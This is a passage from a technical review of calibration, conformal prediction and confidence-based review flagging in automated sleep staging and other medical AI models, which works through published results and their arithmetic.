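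| Smoothed by neighbours | 82.7% | 89.7% | 0.071 | 83.4% | 86.5% | 0.031 |

In all six cases the expected calibration error almost exactly equals the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so within each case nearly all the errors in confidence were in the same direction. This explains why dropout improved two of the networks and harmed the third. Averaging over many runs lowered the confidence of all three, which helped the two overconfident networks but not the other, which uniform smoothing had already made slightly underconfident.

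Fiorillo and colleagues nevertheless used the evenly smoothed network with dropout for the rest of their work, because it was the most accurate. They observed that better calibration did not always improve the uncertainty estimate.

Two years later, Fiorillo and colleagues tried smoothing with the soft consensus, the share of scorers who voted for each stage. For the same small network, without dropout, the ECE was:

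| Recordings | Ordinary labels | Smoothed evenly | Smoothed with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 healthy adults, 5 scorers | 0.163 | 0.059 | 0.016 |
| 55 people with sleep apnoea, 5 scorers | 0.131 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 70 women with disordered breathing, 6 scorers | 0.096 | 0.296 | 0.190 |

Smoothing made calibration much worse on the third database. When trained on the scorers' votes, the network had an average confidence of 56.7% but an accuracy of 75.8%. This is partly because the researchers measured accuracy against the majority label. If 60% of scorers choose Wake, a network that learns the vote share perfectly will have 60% confidence and match the majority every time, which counts as a 40-point calibration error. Yet 60% is the correct probability that a randomly chosen scorer would agree. Scorers disagreed a great deal on this database, where two of the six matched their colleagues'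 consensus on only about 40% of epochs. A hospital that shows confidence scores to clinicians should therefore say whether they mean agreement with a panel's majority or with one more technologist.

Smoothing the labels hardly changed the confidence of a larger network, SimpleSleepNet. Its average confidence was at least 99% with every kind of label on every database, although its accuracy was between 82% and 89%. Fiorillo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the majority label, but that cannot fully explain it. For the healthy adults, they smoothed the labels evenly across stages with α = 0.4, so a network that fitted its targets closely would have given the majority stage a probability of about 0.68. SimpleSleepNet's confidence averaged 0.995.

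These results date from 2021 and 2023 and come from small datasets, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. They do show that correcting a model's overconfidence can make it underconfident, and that the same correction can work on one network and fail on another.

### Temperature scaling and the order of cases

Temperature scaling adjusts a trained model's probabilities by dividing every raw score by a number T before softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled recordings not used in training. Scaling doesn't change which stage has the highest probability, so the hypnogram stays the same.

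The effect on review is easiest to see with a yes-or-no output, such as whether a piece of EEG contains a seizure. Take three cases in which the raw score for the chosen answer exceeds the other by 3, 2 and 1:

| Difference in raw scores | Confidence with T = 1 | Confidence with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The cases are in the same order in both columns. If a clinician has time to check one case in three, the software picks the last case both before and after scaling. If the rule is to check every case with a score below 0.80, the software flags one case before scaling and two afterwards. Song, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *COVER*, state more generally that any strictly increasing adjustment of a score preserves the order of the cases, so what a model can achieve by withholding doubtful answers depends on ranking and not on calibration.

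With five sleep stages, temperature scaling can change how epochs rank by confidence. Setting T = 2 is equivalent to taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose one epoch has probabilities (0.60, 0.40, 0, 0, 0) and another has (0.64, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09). Before scaling, the second has the higher confidence, 0.64 against 0.60. After scaling, the second has 0.8 / (0.8 + 4 × 0.3) = 0.40 and the first has 0.55. This scaling reduces confidence more when the remaining probability is spread over several stages, so even a fixed review quota may pick different epochs afterward.

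### Prediction sets

A model can also express doubt by listing several possible stages. Conformal prediction builds such lists, called prediction sets, so that they contain the true label at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) credits the method to Vladimir Vovk and collaborators, who pioneered it in the 1990s. In its original form, the software retrains the model for every candidate label of every new case. The split version leaves the model alone and needs only some labelled cases that played no part in training. den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, set out the standard recipe, which looks like this for 999 epochs and an error rate of 10%:

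1. For each of the 999 held-out epochs, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the scorer's stage. If the model gave it 0.95, the result is 0.05. If the model gave it 0.10, the result is 0.90.
2. Sort the 999 results from smallest to largest.
3. Take the one at rank (999 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 900 as the cut-off, rounding the rank up when it is not a whole number. Suppose the 900th result is 0.85.
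4. For a new epoch, include every stage whose result would be 0.85 or less, which means every stage with a probability of at least 0.15.

An epoch with probabilities of 0.02 for Wake, 0.41 for N1, 0.52 for N2, 0.01 for N3 and 0.04 for REM gets the prediction set {N1, N2}, while one with 0.99 for N2 gets {N2}.

The 10% rate follows from ranking the new epoch's result, calculated with its true stage, among the 999 held-out results. If the new epoch is the same sort of case as the held-out ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 900, and whenever it is, the set contains the true stage.

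This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. With a poor model, the 900th result is close to 1 and the sets become long. With a very good model, the cut-off might be 0.40, so a stage would need a probability of at least 0.60 to be included. The epoch split between N1 and N2 would then get an empty set, which the software should treat as a flag. COMPOSER, a sepsis model in hospital use, uses conformal prediction to identify patients for whom it should not give a prediction.

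### What the guarantee leaves out

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that the 90% is an average over both the new cases and the random choice of held-out cases. A hospital chooses its held-out cases once, so its coverage (the share of future sets that contain the true stage) depends slightly on which 999 epochs it chose. If those epochs are independent of one another, coverage will usually lie between about 88% and 92%.

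Average coverage over new cases can also hide large differences between patients and between sleep stages. Coverage is 90% overall if it is 95% in nine patients out of ten and 45% in the tenth. If N1 makes up 7% of epochs, coverage is also 90% when the sets contain the true stage for 94% of other epochs but only 37% of N1 epochs. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) warns that sets can reach the target average by covering the easy cases. This would be a serious fault in sleep staging, because technologists need the most help with difficult epochs.

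The argument about ranks also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. Epochs from one night do not satisfy this. A night contains about 960 epochs, so 999 held-out epochs could come almost entirely from one person. If that person had clear, regular sleep, the results would be low and the cut-off too strict for a patient whose sleep is harder to read. The new patient's results would tend to land near the top of the 1,000 ranks. Neighbouring epochs also resemble each other, and a model's errors come in runs, so 999 epochs from a few nights contain much less information than 999 independent ones, and the 88% to 92% range no longer applies.

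One way to restore the guarantee is to hold out 999 people and pick one epoch at random from each. The guarantee then applies to a randomly chosen epoch from a randomly chosen new patient from the same population. Coverage within that patient's night can still be below 90%. With a different population or different equipment, even average coverage across patients may be below 90%, and coverage has fallen short on EEG from new patients.

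### A separate guarantee for each stage

Researchers can strengthen the guarantee by requiring it to hold within each group of cases. *Smarter Together* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) does this for each class in ConMIL, a model for sleep stages and heart recordings. If the true stage is N1, the prediction set should contain N1 at least 90% of the time, and likewise for every other stage. ConMIL also marks which parts of the signal support each class.

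This requires a separate threshold for each stage. To set the one for N1, the software looks only at held-out epochs whose true stage is N1. It lowers the probability that N1 needs for a place in the set until few enough of those epochs are missing it:

(misses + 1) / (held-out N1 epochs + 1) ≤ 0.10

With 100 held-out N1 epochs, the software can allow nine misses, since 10/101 is just under 10%. With fewer than nine epochs, even zero misses would not meet the 10% limit, so N1 would have to appear in every set. Guarantees for rare stages therefore require more recordings.

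Li and colleagues report how often the prediction sets missed each stage in recordings from new people. Their results identify the stages only by number, so the names below follow the order in which the paper lists the stages elsewhere.

| True stage | Missed by a single label | Missed by sets, 10% target | Missed by sets, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 7.2% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| N1 | 77.7% | 7.9% | 2.7% |
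| N2 | 5.9% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| N3 | 10.1% | 8.3% | 4.6% |
| REM | 20.9% | 17.8% | 10.7% |
| Average stages per set | 1 | 1.39 | 1.64 |

Single labels missed N1 more than three times out of four. Prediction sets brought the N1 miss rate below the target while containing only 1.39 stages on average. But they missed REM at nearly twice the target rate, even though overall coverage looked adequate at 91.6%.

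There are at least two likely reasons. The researchers set the thresholds on the same recordings they had used to select the final network, which can make the network look better on those recordings than it is. The number of people was also probably very small. Li and colleagues describe the database as 153 recordings from 78 people, but they count 42,308 epochs, the same number that Fiorillo and colleagues and Song and colleagues give for an older release with 20 people. If they used that release, they set the thresholds on four people, a fifth of the total, and tested them on another four.

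Li and colleagues also give a formula for how far coverage can fall when new patients differ from the held-out ones. As printed, it sums a measure of difference over all the held-out cases. With 1,000 cases that each differ by 0.01, the formula allows a miss rate of up to 10, even though a miss rate cannot exceed 1.

A technologist can use prediction sets to decide which epochs to review, accepting the label if the set has one stage and checking the epoch otherwise. At the 5% target, 3,741 of the 8,910 test epochs had one stage in their set, and the technologist would have to check the other 5,169 (58%). The single labels were correct 96.8% of the time, but accuracy this high is not guaranteed, because the 5% limit on misses applies to all sets together. For example, if 500 of 1,000 sets have one stage and the other 500 have two and always include the correct one, all 50 permitted misses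 can fall among the single labels, which are then correct only 90% of the time.

Under the researchers' own rule, a clinician sees an epoch only when its set contains all five stages, which never happened in the sleep recordings. The other uncertain epochs go to a language model that can read plots, along with the set and pictures of the parts of the signal that support each stage. Qwen2-VL-7B chose the correct stage for 78.0% of these epochs. ConMIL's overall accuracy of 85.8% implies that its own first choice was also correct for about 78% of them, so Qwen2-VL-7B added almost nothing. A second language model, MiMo-VL-7B-RL, did worse at 72.0%. Both are small models, and a stronger one might do better.

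### Choosing how much to review

The simplest rule is to review a fixed share of each night, such as the 5% (about 54 epochs) that Fiorillo and colleagues chose. At two seconds per decision, this takes about two minutes. The rule uses only the ranking of epochs by uncertainty within a night, so the scores don't need to be calibrated.

A quota limits the number of errors that review can catch as well as the work involved. Their model was correct on 84.0% of epochs, which leaves about 174 errors in an average recording of 1,085 epochs. Even if every flagged epoch were an error, reviewing 54 of them would catch only 31% of the errors. A quota also assigns as many checks to a recording that is easy to stage as to one in which the model makes many errors.

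A cut-off on the score itself lets the number of flags vary with the difficulty of the night. The developer can use labelled recordings to set the cut-off, for instance by choosing a tolerable error rate among the epochs that no one will check. Song and colleagues set this rate at 5%. They tested the method on each of 20 people in turn, using 15 of the others to develop the model and its score and the remaining four to choose the cut-off. The method requires a score that ranks epochs well by their risk of error, and new patients who are similar to those in the labelled recordings. The score doesn't have to be calibrated, because the developer counts the errors directly.

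Comparing scores can mislead when each has its own cut-off. When Song and colleagues used the highest probability as the score, the software accepted an average of 31% of each person's epochs without review. A learned score, which also used the output of a second staging model, raised this to 49%. Both error rates were below the 5% target, but they differed, so the comparison reflects both how well each score ranked epochs and where its cut-off fell. The researchers therefore also compared the scores with the same number of epochs accepted from each person, 20,639 in total. The accepted epochs included 1,467 errors with the highest probability and 867 with the learned score, so the learned score ranked epochs better.

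They then refined the learned score to accept as many epochs as possible within the 5% error limit. The refined score accepted 816 more epochs than the original when each used its own cut-off. When both accepted the same number of epochs, the refined score let through slightly more errors (890 against 867). The refinement had moved the cut-off closer to the permitted error rate without improving how the score ranked epochs.

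Neither a quota nor a target error rate takes account of how much an error matters. A cost rule does:

review if (chance of error) × (cost of an error) > (cost of a review)

Song and colleagues trace the trade-off between giving an answer and withholding one to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. If a check takes two seconds and a hospital is willing to use up to 20 seconds of a technologist's time to avoid one wrong label, the hospital should review every epoch whose label has more than a 10% (2/20) chance of being wrong.

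This rule needs calibrated probabilities because it multiplies the probability of error by a cost. If the model puts the chance of error at 7% when it is really 18%, the hospital will skip an epoch that it should have checked, even if the model ranks all epochs perfectly. If every error costs the same, the hospital can do without calibration by trying different cut-offs on labelled recordings and keeping the one with the lowest total cost.

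Some sleep-staging errors matter more than others. Suppose that a review has a loss of 2, confusing N2 with N3 has a loss of 1, and confusing N2 with Wake, which changes total sleep time, has a loss of 10. The model labels two epochs N2 with a probability of 0.6. In the first, the remaining 0.4 belongs to N3, so the expected loss from accepting the label is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and a review isn't worthwhile. In the second, the remaining 0.4 belongs to Wake, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the technologist should check the label. A single cut-off on the highest probability or on entropy would treat these epochs alike, because they have the same value on both measures. Comparing the expected loss with the loss from a review distinguishes them, but requires calibrated probabilities for all five stages.

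The rule also assumes that a review always produces the correct label, but reviewers make mistakes. If a technologist corrects only half of the errors they review, the benefit of a review halves and the 10% limit in the first example rises to 20%. For an ambiguous epoch, the benefit may be even smaller.

Published cut-offs for sleep staging are rarely based on the consequences of missed errors and unnecessary reviews. One cut-off flags epochs with an entropy above 1 bit. Phan and colleagues' examples use a confidence cut-off of 0.5, which corresponds to half the maximum entropy, or 1.16 bits, so the 1-bit rule is stricter. An epoch with probabilities of 0.55 for N2, 0.44 for N3 and 0.01 for N1 has an entropy of 1.06 bits. The 1-bit rule flags this epoch but the 0.5-confidence rule does not, even though the N2 label has a 45% chance of being wrong.

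Neither cut-off corresponds to a single chance of error. At exactly 1 bit, the highest probability can be anything from 0.50, when two stages tie, to about 0.83, when the other four stages share the rest equally. Working backwards through the cost rule gives the relative cost at which a review of such an epoch would just break even:

| | 1 bit | Confidence of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy at the limit | 1.00 bit | 1.16 bits |
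| Chance of a wrong label at the limit | 17% to 50% | 21% to 51% |
| Break-even cost of an error, in reviews | 2 to 6 | 2 to 5 |

These figures assume calibrated probabilities. With an overconfident network, the same cut-offs flag far fewer epochs. When Fiorillo and colleagues trained SimpleSleepNet on ordinary labels, its average confidence on healthy adults was 99.7%, but it mislabelled 13% of epochs. An epoch's uncertainty can reach 1 bit only if its highest probability is about 0.83 or less. With average confidence of 99.7%, at most about 2% of epochs could have been that uncertain, so the 1-bit rule would have sent no more than that for review.

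## Tests on stored sleep recordings: do the scores find the model's mistakes?

Researchers can test an uncertainty score on stored recordings without involving a clinician. They run the model on nights that a person has already labeled, rank the epochs by uncertainty, and count how many of the model's errors fall among the most uncertain ones. In these tests, an error is any model label that differs from the stored label.

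Suppose a model mislabels 150 of 1,000 epochs, and the software flags the 200 most uncertain. Random flags would catch about 30 errors, and a perfect score would catch all 150. If the flagged epochs contain 90 errors, the score has caught 60% of them, and the other 60 errors remain among the 800 epochs that nobody will check. The quantities are linked:

share of errors caught = (share of epochs flagged × error rate among flagged epochs) / overall error rate

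Here that gives 0.20 × 0.45 / 0.15 = 0.60.

Many studies also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on how many epochs the software flags. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, so random scores would give about 50%.

### How many errors the flagged epochs contain

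Phan and colleagues report that the least confident 20% of epochs had an accuracy of about 60% and contained about 65% of all errors. If both figures are right, errors in these epochs made up 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% of all epochs, and the overall error rate was 8% / 0.65 = 12.3%. That matches SleepTransformer's accuracy of 87.7% on the Sleep Heart Health Study, a database of 5,791 people. But they attribute these figures to SleepEDF-78, a database of 78 healthy people, where SleepTransformer was less accurate even when it had already been trained on the larger database.

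| Overall accuracy | Errors caught, if 40% of flagged labels are wrong | Flagged labels that are wrong, if 65% of errors are caught |
|---|---|---|
| 87.7% (larger database) | 65% | 40% |
| 84.9% (SleepEDF-78, pre-trained) | 53% | 49% |
| 81.4% (SleepEDF-78, from scratch) | 43% | 60% |

The two figures may come from the larger database, or the 60% may be the error rate of the network trained from scratch, mistaken for its accuracy. The text is unclear, so the flagged fifth of epochs may have contained anywhere from 43% to 65% of the errors. Flagging half of all epochs caught more than 90% of the errors.

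Phan and colleagues use a confidence cut-off of 0.5 in their examples. At that cut-off, the software would flag only about 10% of epochs per night in SleepEDF-78. Even if every flagged epoch were misclassified, the flags would catch at most two-thirds of the more accurate network's errors.

Bechny and colleagues ran a much larger test. They adapted U-Sleep to recordings from the university hospital in Bern, then tested it on 4,361 other nights from the same hospital. Physicians who had also scored training recordings had scored 423 of these nights. Two senior physicians who had scored none of the training recordings had scored the rest, 1,966 and 1,972 nights each. The paper gives the share of epochs that a physician would have to review to reach a given accuracy. The rise in accuracy equals the share of epochs whose labels the review corrects, which gives the share of errors caught:

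| Who scored the nights | Accuracy before review | Flagged to reach 90% | Errors caught | Flagged to reach 95% | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar physicians | 82.5% | 16.5% | 43% | 32.2% | 71% |
| New physician A | 84.2% | 9.8% | 37% | 25.5% | 68% |
| New physician B | 80.7% | 19.0% | 48% | 37.0% | 74% |

When the target was 90%, about half of the flagged labels were wrong. A physician would have to check nearly half of the night's recording to catch 90% of the errors.

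Rusanen, Jouan and colleagues (2024) obtained a similar result with a different network, aSAGA, in *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model*. They trained it on 710 nights from a hospital in Brisbane and tested it on 56 people with sleep apnoea from another database. Five technologists had scored each night, and the majority label was the reference. Flagging 40% of epochs caught over 80% of the disagreements between aSAGA and the majority.

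Across these studies, checking the most uncertain fifth of the night finds roughly half of the errors, and finding nine-tenths requires checking about half the night. This is far better than random checking, but a perfect score would find every error by flagging only the 15% to 20% of epochs that the model gets wrong.

### Which score ranks errors best

Rusanen and colleagues compared five scores, all simple functions of the five stage probabilities. When less than 10% of epochs were flagged, the choice of score made almost no difference. Between 10% and 75%, entropy did worse than the other scores, including the highest stage probability. This fits the earlier argument that when the probability is split mainly between two neighbouring stages, entropy is too low for how often the label is wrong.

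The Bern recordings show the same order, although the gap is small. The best score there came from a second network, which learns to predict the probability that U-Sleep gave to the scorer's stage, rather than the 1-or-0 mark described earlier. If U-Sleep gives N2 a probability of 0.6 and N1 0.3, and the scorer chose N1, the target is 0.3. The second network receives U-Sleep's probabilities and some of U-Sleep's internal features for a run of epochs. Bechny and colleagues also trained it to predict 0 for epochs that physicians had been unable to score, often because an electrode had recorded nothing.

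| AUROC | Familiar physicians | New physician A | New physician B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 76.4% | 80.1% | 79.6% |
| Highest probability | 76.5% | 82.4% | 81.1% |
| Second network | 85.7% | 85.6% | 82.5% |

The second network beat the highest probability by 9.2 points for the familiar physicians but by only 3.2 and 1.4 points for the new ones. It may have partly learned the habits of the people who scored its training data. A clinic that buys the software will usually have new scorers, so the smaller gains are the better guide. Even those may be too high, because all the nights came from one hospital, and a different clinic would also have different equipment and patients.

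Bechny and colleagues conclude that a cut-off on the score works better than flagging a fixed percentage of each night, because the fixed percentages had AUROCs of only 56% to 61%. These low figures probably result more from using AUROC than from flagging a fixed percentage. Each epoch is either flagged or not, and AUROC tends to be lower for a yes-or-no flag than for the graded score it is based on. For example, a flag that marks 25% of errors and 7% of correct labels has an AUROC of (0.25 + 0.93) / 2 = 59%, no matter how well the underlying score ranks the epochs.

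### A review that no physician carried out

The Bern researchers simulated physician review by changing every flagged label that differed from the physician's stored label to match it. Agreement with the physician reached a κ of 0.90 after simulated review of 25.6% of epochs for the familiar physicians, 18.8% for new physician A and 29.0% for new physician B.

Under this procedure, κ rises whichever epochs the software flags. For the familiar physicians, it started at 0.75, so reaching 0.90 meant removing about 60% of the disagreement. With random flags, that would have required checking about 60% of epochs. Compared with random flagging, the score cut the necessary checking by more than half.

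The simulated reviewer also always chooses the label already on file. A real reviewer would not always do so, particularly on the hardest epochs. In *Fully-automated sleep staging* (Strøm, Skjærbæk and colleagues, 2026), the study of Parkinson's disease and REM sleep behaviour disorder, a second person rescored 31 nights. On the 21 nights where the model and the original scorer had disagreed badly, the two human scorers chose the same stage for only 66% of epochs.

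Of every 1,000 epochs scored by the familiar Bern physicians, 165 are flagged. U-Sleep labels 825 of the 1,000 correctly, including 90 of the flagged ones. The simulated reviewer matches the stored label on every flagged epoch, which raises the total to 900. A reviewer who matched it on 66% of them would get 109 right, raising the total to only 844. The Bern data can't show which total is nearer the truth, because only one physician scored each night.

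A stored label can be wrong, so a mismatch with it isn't proof of a mistake. Phan and colleagues describe an epoch that SleepTransformer labelled N3 and the scorer labelled N1. The epochs before it were N3 and those after it N2, and the signal contained features of both. They argue that the scorer's N1 is the doubtful label. A simulated review would replace the N3 with N1, and the change would count as an improvement.

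At a κ of 0.90, about 40% of the original disagreements remain. For the familiar physicians, this is about 7% of epochs, or 67 in a night of 960. Nobody reviews these epochs because their confidence scores are above the cut-off. Flagging more epochs finds these errors only slowly, and catching 95% of all errors requires reviewing up to 60% of the night.

Bechny and colleagues show one such case, in a recording from a 44-year-old woman with hypersomnolence (excessive sleepiness). About an hour and three-quarters into the night, U-Sleep's staging briefly differed from the physician's, with high confidence. The epochs on either side had low confidence, and the researchers suggest that these might draw the physician's attention to the whole stretch. This is more likely to work if the software shows the entire hypnogram with confidence as a coloured background, as theirs does, than if it jumps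 from one flagged epoch to the next.

None of these tests measured how long review takes. At two seconds per decision, reviewing the flagged 25.6% of a 960-epoch night would take about eight minutes, compared with 32 minutes for the whole night. It would probably take longer in practice, because flagged epochs are harder than average and a reviewer may also have to look at neighbouring epochs.

### Where the flags fall

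SleepTransformer's low-confidence epochs were mostly N1 and often at a change of stage. Other models also have lower confidence on N1. *LLM-Assisted Label Noise Correction for EEG-Based Sleep Stage Classification* (2026) reports a mean confidence of 0.71 for N1 and between 0.85 and 0.92 for every other stage. In the study by Strøm and colleagues, mean confidence was 0.58 for N1 and 0.80 for whole recordings. In every stage, confidence was also lower for epochs that contained an arousal.

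These are the places where people disagree as well, so Rusanen and colleagues tested the overlap directly. They used the Sleep Revolution project's 50 nights with ten scorers each, all recorded at home. For each epoch they calculated:

disagreement = 1 − Σ p²

Here p is the share of technologists who chose each stage, and the result is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the ten (with replacement) would differ. They then applied the same formula to aSAGA's probabilities. An epoch that scored above 0.6 counted as a "grey area".

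aSAGA's grey areas included 54% of the technologists' grey areas among epochs that all ten had scored without reservation, and 61% among epochs that at least one had marked as uncertain. In a typical night aSAGA flagged 10.3% of epochs, so random flags would have found far fewer.

However, the cut-off of 0.6 makes this a narrow test. If five technologists choose N1 and five choose N2, the disagreement is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, the highest possible for a split between two stages, so the epoch doesn't count. A 5:4:1 split also falls short at 0.58, while a 5:3:2 split reaches 0.62. The test therefore leaves out ordinary disputes between two neighbouring stages and covers only epochs on which the panel's choices were spread over three or more stages, a median of 2.4% of epochs per night. Dei Rossi and colleagues provide better evidence on disagreement in general. Their combined networks ranked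 a disputed epoch above an undisputed one up to 83% of the time.

aSAGA also flagged about four times as many epochs as the technologists' own votes did. Rusanen and colleagues suggest that the recording equipment may explain this. They had trained aSAGA on standard laboratory signals, and the home recordings used electrodes on the forehead. An unfamiliar signal can raise the model's uncertainty across the night, and a fixed cut-off then produces more flags. They propose letting the technologist adjust the cut-off for each recording.

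### Keeping only the clearest REM sleep

Some uses of a hypnogram don't need every epoch. To diagnose REM sleep behaviour disorder, a specialist looks for muscle activity during REM sleep. A few minutes of definite REM sleep are more useful for this than an hour that includes some wakefulness. Strøm and colleagues therefore had U-Sleep accept an epoch as REM only if its probability exceeded a threshold:

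| Threshold | Accepted epochs that the scorer also called REM | Scorer's REM epochs that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | about 89% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 53% |

The bottom two rows are the paper's figures. The 89% follows from the model's average score for REM sleep and is approximate.

The rise from 85% to 95.5% is a gain in precision, the share of accepted epochs that are correct, although Strøm and colleagues call it specificity. Specificity, the share of non-REM and Wake epochs that the model keeps out of REM, was already about 98% because REM is a small part of the night.

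With a confidence threshold of 0.8, 323 of the 339 people still had at least five minutes of REM sleep. This result doesn't depend on a reviewer, real or simulated, so this is one of the more practical uses of a confidence score. It is still unclear whether the accepted epochs lead to the same diagnosis. The threshold removes about a third of REM sleep, and arousals lower confidence. Guidelines already tell specialists to leave out REM epochs with arousals, so some of the loss is intended. But if the disturbed parts of REM sleep also contain more of the abnormal muscle activity, the threshold could make a patient look healthier.

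### Confidence as a warning about the whole night

A clinic could average the model's confidence over all epochs in a recording and use the result to decide whether a technologist should score the night from scratch. Strøm and colleagues tested this average on the same 339 people, 250 of whom had Parkinson's disease or isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder. Mean confidence accounted for 40% of the variation in κ between nights, and κ was 0.011 higher for each extra percentage point of confidence. Agreement tended to be lower for older patients, but age made no significant difference once the researchers adjusted for confidence.

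A formula that combined confidence with age, sex and a few other measures predicted a night's κ with an average error of 0.052. The error is this small partly because most nights had similar values. The mean κ was 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.09, so predicting 0.74 for every night would give an average error of about 0.07.

Two of the worst nights show how such a warning can fail. The model's agreement with the original scorer was very poor (κ of 0.26 and 0.32), but its mean confidence was 0.70 and 0.76, not far below the average of 0.80. At 0.011 κ per percentage point of confidence, those values correspond to κ of about 0.63 and 0.70. When a second person rescored the nights, the model's agreement with the new scoring was higher, at 0.50 and 0.55. Strøm and colleagues take this as a sign that confidence can predict how much human scorers will differ. It also suggests that the original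 labels were partly responsible for the low agreement, in which case a technologist's fresh scoring might not have been more reliable than the model's.

In the Bern study, the correlation between a night's mean confidence and its accuracy ranged from 0.58 to 0.81 across groups of patients with different diagnoses. A correlation of 0.63 would account for 40% of the variation, so the two studies agree fairly well. In 76 children under six, whose sleep is scored by slightly different rules, U-Sleep's accuracy fell to 71%, but the correlation was still 0.62.

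A warning would be most valuable in a clinic that played no part in developing the model. When Strøm and colleagues applied their model to 204 patients from a Danish sleep centre, mean κ fell to 0.64. Their confidence results cover only people left out of training at the two centres that supplied the training recordings, so they don't show whether confidence at the new centre fell along with agreement. If it stayed near 0.80, it would not have warned clinicians of the decline.

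### Uncertainty during training as well as afterwards

*U-PASS* (Heremans, Seedat and colleagues, 2023) used uncertainty to choose training data and adapt the model to individual patients, and then to select epochs for an expert to review. The study used recordings from 90 people over 60 with suspected sleep apnoea, half of them for training. Sleep is harder to stage in this group than in the healthy volunteers in many public databases.

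During training, the researchers tracked the probability the network gave to the correct stage of each sleep epoch in the training data. They counted an epoch as having high data uncertainty if this probability stayed near 50%, and high model uncertainty if it changed a great deal. The epochs with the most data uncertainty were mainly N1, and those with the most model uncertainty tended to be unusual epochs at the edges of the training data.

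The procedure then had four steps:

1. The researchers compared sets of recording channels. Going from one to five channels reduced data uncertainty and gave the largest improvement of the two steps that concerned training data.
2. They deleted the 1% of training epochs with the most data uncertainty, about 440 epochs. This improved accuracy by a relative 0.4%.
3. They adapted the network to each new patient. Before each of ten further rounds of training, it received the stored labels for another 1% of that patient's night, chosen by entropy.
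4. They set aside the most uncertain epochs of the adapted network's output for an expert.

Step 3 helped mainly in the 40% of recordings with the highest model uncertainty and made little difference in the rest. An estimate of model uncertainty for a whole night therefore identified where an expert's labels would be useful. This is a less demanding task than guiding decisions about individual cases, and De Jong and colleagues doubt that current methods can separate the two kinds of uncertainty well enough for that.

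With 20% of epochs set aside, accuracy on the rest was 85%. Heremans and colleagues compare this with a baseline of 75%, but the baseline also includes the hardest fifth of epochs. If an expert labelled that fifth perfectly, accuracy over the whole night would be 0.8 × 85% + 20% = 88%. The remaining errors, all in the accepted epochs, make up 12% of all epochs. Unless adaptation made the network worse than the baseline, it mislabelled at most 25% of all epochs, so the epochs set aside contained at most 13/25, or 52%, of the errors. This is close to the results from Bern.

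The best score at that level was the network's confidence on the most similar training epochs, weighted by similarity. It was usually only slightly better than entropy. Its advantage is that it can be used to explain why an epoch was flagged: either the epoch resembles nothing in the training data, or it resembles training epochs that were themselves ambiguous. Heremans and colleagues accept that in the second case a doctor may do no better than the model, but point out that the doctor can still act, for instance by repairing a broken electrode or repeating the measurement.

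### Watches and other devices without brain waves

Consumer devices estimate sleep stages from heart rate and movement, which contain much less information about sleep than brain waves do. Wang (2026), in *How Far Can Wearable-Compatible Signals Go?*, measured the difference by training the same small network on several kinds of signal. The network's κ was 0.80 with brain waves and eye movements, but 0.26 with heart rate and movement data from an Apple Watch. With laboratory recordings of heart rhythm, breathing and blood oxygen, it was 0.45, or 0.49 when the software also took account of which stages usually follow each other.

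Wang tested confidence scores on the laboratory signals, from 195 people, and not on the watch data:

| Epochs kept, most confident first | κ on those epochs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.62 |
| 30% | 0.71 |

The score clearly ranks epochs by reliability. But even after discarding 70% of the night, the network agreed with the scorers less well than the brain-wave version did with none discarded. Some of the gain comes from changing the mix of stages. When Wang discarded all epochs with a confidence below 0.7, only 34% of N1 epochs remained, which made the test easier. Wang recommends leaving N1 out of such reports or merging it with N2 as "light sleep".

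Wang describes the network as well calibrated, but a rising κ shows only that its more confident predictions tend to be more accurate. Its mean confidence over all epochs was about 70%. With these proportions of sleep stages, a κ of 0.45 implies an accuracy of roughly 60%, so the network was probably overconfident by about 10 percentage points.

There is even less evidence from wrist sensors. *SleepGMUformer* (2025) includes a dataset of wrist heart rate and motion, but illustrates its confidence scores with one night from one person.

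Wang suggests flagging doubtful epochs for human review or telling the user what share of the night the device staged with high confidence. Only the second is realistic for a watch, because a technologist reviewing a flagged epoch would see only heart rate and movement, not the signals that the scoring rules require.

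## Tests on stored heart, brain and intensive-care data

On stored sleep recordings, the most uncertain fifth of epochs contains roughly half of a model's errors. A sleep-staging model chooses among five stages, and most nights contain all five. Many other medical models look for a condition that most patients don't have. When a model looks for strokes in intensive care, the correct answer is usually "no", so it can be right most of the time without having learned anything about strokes. Withholding such a model's uncertain answers can make its measured performance worse.

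### Withholding answers in intensive care

In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) trained neural networks to predict the probability that a patient had each of 25 conditions during a stay in intensive care. Each condition affected between 6% and 45% of patients. One network used measurements taken over time, another used a chest X-ray, and a third, MedFuse, combined the two. All the data came from one hospital in Boston.

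The AUROC in this study is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. (In the sleep studies, it compared wrong labels with correct ones.) The researchers also calculated a selective AUROC:

1. The software ranks patients by the entropy of their yes-or-no probability, which is highest at 50%.
2. It withholds the answer for the most uncertain patients and calculates the AUROC for the rest.
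3. It repeats this with many cut-offs, withholding more patients each time.
4. The area under the resulting curve is the selective AUROC, which is in effect an average over all the cut-offs.

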